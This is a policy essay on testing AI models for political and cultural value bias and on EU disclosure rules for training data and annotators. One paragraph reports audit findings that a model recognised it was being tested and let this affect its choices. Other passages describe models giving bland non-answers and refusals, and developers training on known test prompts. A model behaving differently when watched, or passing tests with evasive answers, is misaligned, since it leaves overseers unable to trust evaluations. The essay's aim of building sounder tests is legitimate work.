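Americans disagree about which direction of change would improve AI's political answers. Vice President JD Vance has warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, accuses Vance of overlooking Elon Musk, whom Molloy describes as the one developer "who's been caught doing it". The same test score might well reassure one of them and alarm the other.

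A seemingly neutral target can also produce odd behaviour. One idea is to train a model until talking to it has no effect on how people vote. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) points out that people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. A model trained this way would try to stop them from doing so, perhaps by hiding important information or even lying.

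Even-handedness is a more sensible aim, but testing for it depends on which debates the tester chooses. OpenAI took its topics mainly from the platforms of the major American parties, added cultural issues such as parenting, and began with American English. It reports early signs that the five faults it measures are similar in other regions, but this doesn't make its topics the right ones elsewhere. Anthropic also focused mainly on American politics. Neither party's platform deals much with whether a grown woman should defer to her parents before moving abroad. A model could treat Republicans and Democrats equally and still answer as if the decision were hers alone, as most people in both parties would.

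A tester can avoid choosing one target by reporting a model's distance from several reference populations. Suppose one model is 0.20 from American opinion on family questions and 0.45 from Indonesian opinion, while another is 0.32 from American opinion and 0.30 from Indonesian. The Jakarta bank would choose the second model and an insurer in Ohio might choose the first, and neither would need a regulator to decide whose values are correct. Averaging the distances into one score would reopen the argument over how much each population's views should count.

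### Bland answers and familiar questions

A model can also look neutral by not taking a consistent position. Suppose 80% of Americans and 20% of Indonesians think someone should take a job abroad. If a model recommends the job exactly half the time, its earth mover's distance from each population is 0.30. The equal distances make it look fair, but it matches neither population and its advice is no better than a coin toss.

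AI graders can miss answers that are polite and neutral but don't do what the user asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them had this problem. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which also refused 9% of requests in the main test, more than any other model. Anthropic reports refusals separately, which helps, but testers also need to count answers that technically aren't refusals but have no substance. Asking for practical advice rather than an opinion would make such answers easier to spot.

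Developers can also train on a test once they know the questions. Because Anthropic released its prompts, outsiders can check its work, but any developer can also train on the prompts. A high score could then mean only that the model has learned to handle 1,350 particular pairs. The remedy is to keep some questions secret. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii did not have the Gender Shades photographs while they were improving their software, so they could not simply train on the test.

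Test questions are harder to keep secret from a chatbot's developer, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. An independent tester would need to replace the questions regularly or get the developer to agree not to keep them. It would also need enough questions to tell models apart. A score of 95% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points with 1,000 pairs, but more than 4 points with 100, which is too wide to separate most of the models in Anthropic's table.

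Even with new questions, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic looks inside its models for signs of this during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour. The audits were about misconduct rather than values, but a survey question about divorce is probably even easier to recognise as a test. Questions that resemble ordinary requests would reduce this problem.

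### Who does the testing

When a company tests its own product, it can choose the measure that makes the product look best. IBM repeated the Gender Shades test on its updated software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only predictions made with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the difficult faces. Both figures may be accurate, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have thought IBM had nearly solved the problem.

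A company that had to publish "a bias score" could likewise run several political tests and report the best result. GPT-5 was OpenAI's least biased model on OpenAI's own test but came fifth out of six on Anthropic's. The two tests measure different things, and Anthropic warns that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for its three 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot, a website run largely by AI, could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). It ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and graders from other companies judged them even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. That is consistent with 99%, but also with a true rate as low as 82%. This is weak evidence about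 Claude, but it shows how easily an outsider can run such a check. An outsider would need Anthropic's help to check a claim about the nationality of its annotators.

Independent testers would still have to choose questions, languages and graders, and someone would have to pay them, but they could apply the same choices to every company. They could also have people from each reference population grade some of the answers, which would show whether AI graders miss things that Indonesians, for example, notice.

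### What a description of the data still adds

The table compares a description of data and annotators with two kinds of test result.

| | Data and annotators | Political even-handedness | Distance from several populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | What went into the model | How evenly it treats two sides of a debate | How closely its answers match each population's |
| Which direction is better | Unclear, except at the extremes | More even, though people dispute what counts | Depends on the customer |
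| Can an outsider check it? | Rarely without the developer's help | Yes | Yes, where survey data exist |
| Easiest way to game it | Add translations, or hire new annotators and keep the old guidelines | Train on known prompts, or give bland answers | Train on known survey questions |
| Main blind spot | How the model answers | Debates the tester left out | People whom nobody has surveyed |

Developers already seem more willing to publish test results than to describe their data. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports test results for political even-handedness, opposing viewpoints and refusals, each with and without standing instructions. The same document describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, without giving each language's share. Anthropic explains what its crowd workers do and says it expects their employers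 to treat them fairly, but doesn't say where the workers live. Test results reveal little about how a company builds its models, and good results are good publicity. But a company that can choose what to publish has little reason to publish bad results.

Information about inputs is most useful after a test has found a problem. Microsoft fixed its software partly by expanding its training data and collecting more varied photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. An engineer who sees a 20.8% error rate needs to look at the data to find out why it is so high. The data would probably help less with value bias, since adding Indian text to a finished model did not reliably make its values more Indian. The guidelines for annotators might be more useful there.

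Describing the training data would also help testers interpret a good score. If a developer disclosed that it had trained on published survey questions, a close match with Indonesian opinion on those questions would mean much less. Testers could then write new questions, or focus on areas where the developer had relied heavily on translated text.

Tests can't show whether a model's answers lean away from a group's views if nobody has recorded those views. A national survey of one or two thousand Poles, for example, is unlikely to include enough Kashubian speakers to measure their opinions separately. If a developer sold a Kashubian chatbot without employing any Kashubian annotators, disclosing that might be the only public warning that the chatbot's answers needed checking.

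## Which disclosure rule would have the best chance of working?

The most promising rule would probably have independent testers publish how closely each model's answers match the views of several populations, alongside the developer's account of its data, annotators and guidelines. Inspectors would check that account confidentially. No government has tried this combination, so the case for it depends on how narrower rules have worked or failed.

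### A draft form

Developers would fill in the form separately for each language. A regulator would choose the languages, for example every official EU language plus any other with many users, so that no developer could avoid reporting a zero by leaving a language out.

| Field | Who could use it | How to check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens after filtering, both raw and as sampled in training, with the amount of distinct text | Researchers, downstream developers | Inspect a random sample and the training records | Cut the English text, or add spam in other languages |
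| Regions the text comes from, with an "unknown" category | Researchers | Trace a sample of pages to their publishers | Guess the regions, or put most text under "unknown" |
| Share of synthetic and machine-translated text | Testers, the developer's own engineers | Compare with records of what the developer generated or bought | Buy translations and count them as human writing |
| Annotators' countries and languages, in bands, with their share of the work | Business customers, researchers | Inspect contracts and payment records | Replace the annotators but keep the guidelines |
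| Rating guidelines and written principles, including instructions to AI raters | Business customers, journalists | Ask annotators what they received, and test whether the model follows it | Publish general principles and keep rulings on hard cases private |
| Distance from several reference populations | Business customers, journalists, regulators | Repeat the test with new questions | Train on known survey questions, or give bland answers |

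The form needs several figures for text because repetition and translation can together inflate a language's share. Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens after filtering. Of these, 50 billion are Indonesian, including 20 billion machine-translated from English. The developer trains the model on the Indonesian text three times, so it makes up 1.5% of the 10 trillion training tokens. Without fixed definitions, the developer could truthfully report 1.5%, although Indonesian text written by people is only 0.3% of the corpus.

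Much of the text would probably have no known region, and the regulator should accept "unknown" as an honest answer. The regulator would define what evidence makes a region known, such as a publisher's stated address. Developers seem to draw on much the same public web pages, so a developer that reported far more "unknown" text than its rivals would have to explain why.

For annotators, the bands could be none, 1 to 19, 20 to 99, and 100 or more. Five people who rate Kashubian answers would appear as "1 to 19". A zero would stay visible, because that is what a customer most needs to know. Developers would report countries and languages in separate tables, because a combined table could identify the only Kashubian speaker working from Norway. A developer that relied on AI raters would report that it had no annotators and publish the AI's instructions.

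Developers should not run the value tests or choose the questions. A fee like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act could pay for the tests. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists an annual supervisory fee among the duties of the largest platforms and search engines.

### A register and a stricter template

Some of these fields would need a new law, because the AI Act requires only a summary. But the European Commission could improve its template, and two groups have proposed how.

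Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation drafted a stricter blueprint before the Commission released its version. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), the blueprint would have required developers to report exact dataset sizes and to describe their filtering, sampling and annotation in enough detail for research on bias. Developers would also have listed the top 5% of domains, or 100,000, separately for text, images and video. The Commission instead requires the top 10% "in a representative manner across all modalities". Open Future warns that a developer could read this as meaning one combined list, in which large text sites crowd out the sources of images and video.

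A combined list could hide small languages in the same way. Suppose a developer crawls 1 million domains, of which 10,000 are Bulgarian. If most Bulgarian sites are small, very few will be among the 100,000 largest. A separate list for each language would name the 1,000 largest Bulgarian sites.

Open Future expects the major developers' domain lists to be nearly identical, so the lists may not help a buyer choose between models. The fields on sampling, synthetic text and guidelines therefore matter more.

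The AI Accountability Lab considers finding the summaries a larger problem. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host them all on one portal, with an online form that guides developers through each field. They also want standard fields for the version, the date and earlier versions, and a link to the base model's summary when a developer has modified someone else's model. Once Mistral has a summary, that link would take a Polish buyer of Bielik straight to it. Developers should state when they have no information, because a blank can mean either "none" or "not reported". The lab also recommends testing the fields on their intended users, which would be an inexpensive way to learn whether, for example, a bank understands "sampled share".

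In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard shows how much work a register would save. Maynard collected summaries for 11 models from seven developers, who had published them in several formats. The completed template for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 was inside an interactive app, so Maynard had to extract it from the source code.

Reports under the DSA have a similar problem. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the platforms' risk assessments and audits legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, put the reports in a searchable library, which AI assistants can query. Intermediaries are evidently willing to make reports searchable, but with a machine-readable register they could spend that time analyzing the contents.

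### Lighter rules for small developers

Small developers have coped well with the current template. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that if small teams and open-source projects can publish good summaries, well-funded labs can too. The draft form is much more demanding, though, and three academics who release a Kashubian model shouldn't have to pay for an inspection of their data.

A lighter version could require only the share of training data in each language, a link to the base model's entry and any guidelines the developer used. The regulator's testers would run the value tests, and developers that publish their full training data would need no confidential inspection. The threshold should depend on the number of users rather than staff, since a small company can run a popular chatbot. Exempting some developers would also help researchers measure the rule's effect, as the exemption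 for small water suppliers did.

### Public form, confidential filing or researcher access?

Developers would object less to filing their data mix confidentially with a regulator, which could see exact figures and samples without revealing them to rivals. The DSA already works partly this way. According to Peers, the largest platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators and undergo independent audits, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for violations.

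But a confidential filing puts no pressure on a developer unless the regulator cares about the subject and has a standard to apply. The AI Office's first requests were about copyright and safety. American water suppliers improved after they had to report violations to the public as well as the government. Confidential inspection is therefore more promising as a check on a public form than on its own.

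Researchers with access to the data could analyze it in much more depth. They could compare each language's share of the data with the values measured in many models, or find out whether the Indonesian text came from newspapers or online shops. The DSA is an early test of how well such access works.

Article 40(4) of the DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National regulators vet the applications, and Ireland's handles most because most of the big platforms have their EU base there. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election.

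About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven conditions. The team worked at two Dutch universities but failed to prove they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept some of the blame, since they applied before regulators had published much guidance. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

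Few others seem to have done better. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026), reporting on a 16 September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that regulators had not yet approved any. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to study Google. The accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had started the process but not yet received data. Either way, hardly any researchers had obtained data almost eleven months after the portal opened.

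Approval would not end the delays, because a platform can still appeal, ask for changes to the request or go to mediation, as the law firm Matheson points out. Researchers who had met with platforms report in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) that some platforms would rather test outsiders' hypotheses themselves. As a reason for caution, they cite research carried out with Meta that made its platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because Meta had not revealed temporary changes to its algorithms. Researchers also often need data to win the grants that would pay for their data applications.

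When platforms handle data requests themselves, the outcome depends heavily on the company. Bruns's *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (2026) summarises results that researchers reported to a tracker. X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The data platforms supplied was often incomplete.

Article 40 will soon apply to one major chatbot, ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should extend to training data, because that data affects the quality and inclusivity of what users read. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function,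 and it is unclear how far it covers ordinary conversations.

Even if OpenAI cooperated fully, Article 40 would be a poor fit for value bias. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) limit it to research on systemic risks in the EU. A study of how ChatGPT treats Bulgarian views might qualify as research on discrimination or elections, but one about Indonesians in Indonesia probably wouldn't. The Jakarta bank couldn't apply at all because, according to Bruns, applicants must be free from commercial interests. Researchers comparing two companies would need to apply separately for each.

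A rule for AI could avoid some of these problems by defining a standard data package in advance, such as a random sample of training documents in each language and anonymised ratings linked to the guidelines. Pierri and colleagues recommend something similar for platforms, with datasets sorted by sensitivity and standard sharing agreements. A regulator could then give a research team one approval covering every developer. Until such a system has worked somewhere, researcher access should supplement a public form, because a rule that relied on researcher access alone might produce nothing for years.

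### Could governments use the results to press for official views?

If testers publish how far a model's answers are from national opinion, a government can demand that the developer reduce the gap. An Indonesian minister could threaten to block a chatbot until it moved closer to "Indonesian values", and might mean official doctrine rather than what Indonesians think. Using surveys to measure opinion only partly protects against this, because people in repressive countries may give the answers they think officials want, and a model that matched those answers would repeat the official line.

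Keeping the results secret wouldn't remove this danger, because any government can question a chatbot itself and make its demands in private. If dated versions of the guidelines were on a public register, outsiders could at least see what had changed. Developers should also have to report any changes to data or guidelines made at a government's request. The American guidance on AI purchasing already lets agencies ask vendors about changes made to satisfy other governments. Regulators should publish distances from several populations without setting a pass mark.

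These safeguards would expose some pressure, but they wouldn't stop a government that can close its market to a company. The rule would also face political attacks from the other direction. Pierri and colleagues describe tariff threats and campaigns that portray the DSA as censorship. A rule on measuring models' values would be an easier target than one about advertising data.

### Would acting directly achieve more?

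Disclosure is an indirect way to change a model. Governments could instead pay for the missing data, by digitising Kashubian books, commissioning new Indonesian writing or surveying groups whose views nobody has recorded. Where the text doesn't exist, this would do far more than requiring developers to disclose its absence. But developers could ignore the new text, and it might not change their models' values, since the Indian models still leaned American after training on local material. Funding seems more likely to improve models' knowledge of a place than to change their values.

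Developers could also let users choose the values behind the advice they get, such as how much weight to give family duty or religious teaching. This would suit both a devout user in Jakarta and her secular neighbour, whereas a default based on the national average could not. It works only if the model can follow the choice accurately, and the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested imitated Egyptians less well than Americans. Many people would probably never change the setting, so any value bias in the developer's default would still affect them.

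Required testing is the most convincing alternative, and it is already part of the draft form. A legislature that could require only one field should choose the test results, because the other fields mainly help to explain them. It could go further and limit how far a model's answers may be from some population's views. It would then have to choose the population, and developers might meet the limit by making the model's answers bland.

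### How to find out whether the rule worked

A good evaluation would use difference-in-differences, the national water study's method, to compare models covered by the rule with models that are not. For example, if covered models moved 0.04 closer to Bulgarian opinion after the rule took effect and uncovered models moved 0.02 closer, the estimated effect would be 0.02.

The EU's separate deadlines for new and old models are badly suited to testing whether disclosure works. Maynard points out that whether a company had published a summary depended mostly on whether it had released a new model. Comparing new models with old ones would therefore confuse the effect of the rule with two years of technical progress. The rule also can't change an old model unless its developer retrains it. Open Future raises the possibility that developers will present new models as updates of old ones to get the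 later deadline, which would let them choose which group their models are in.

A regulator could instead assign starting dates to developers at random. The difficulty is that there are too few developers. If the change in distance between releases had a standard deviation of 0.05, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 would be:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 98

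The AI Accountability Lab's December list has 80 summaries, many from the same companies, so 196 separate developers would be hard to find.

Assigning dates to languages would work better. Suppose the form covers 24 languages besides English, and the regulator draws 12 at random for the first two years. Every developer publishes its entries for those 12, while testers measure all 24 and keep the results for the other 12 private. Each model's results can then be compared between the two sets of languages, since general technical progress should affect both. With 20 developers and the same standard deviation for each language, the study could detect an effect of about 0.013. That figure is optimistic because it treats the results as independent, although developers share many sources.

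With this design, a developer might improve its model's Bulgarian by neglecting Romanian, which would exaggerate the measured effect, or improve both at once, which would hide the effect. Researchers would need to report the change in each set of languages as well as the difference between them.

They should also record the models' answers before the legislature passes the rule, because companies withdraw old models and may act before the deadline, as food manufacturers did with trans fat. The questions should stay secret and include requests for practical advice. Repeating the analysis with false starting dates, as Baker and colleagues did for water, would show whether the two sets of languages were already diverging before the rule.

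The register would also show whether developers had changed their training text or guidelines. If the Bulgarian share of the text rose but the models moved no closer to Bulgarian opinion, developers were changing the wrong thing. If neither the text nor the guidelines changed, disclosure had probably put too little pressure on developers.
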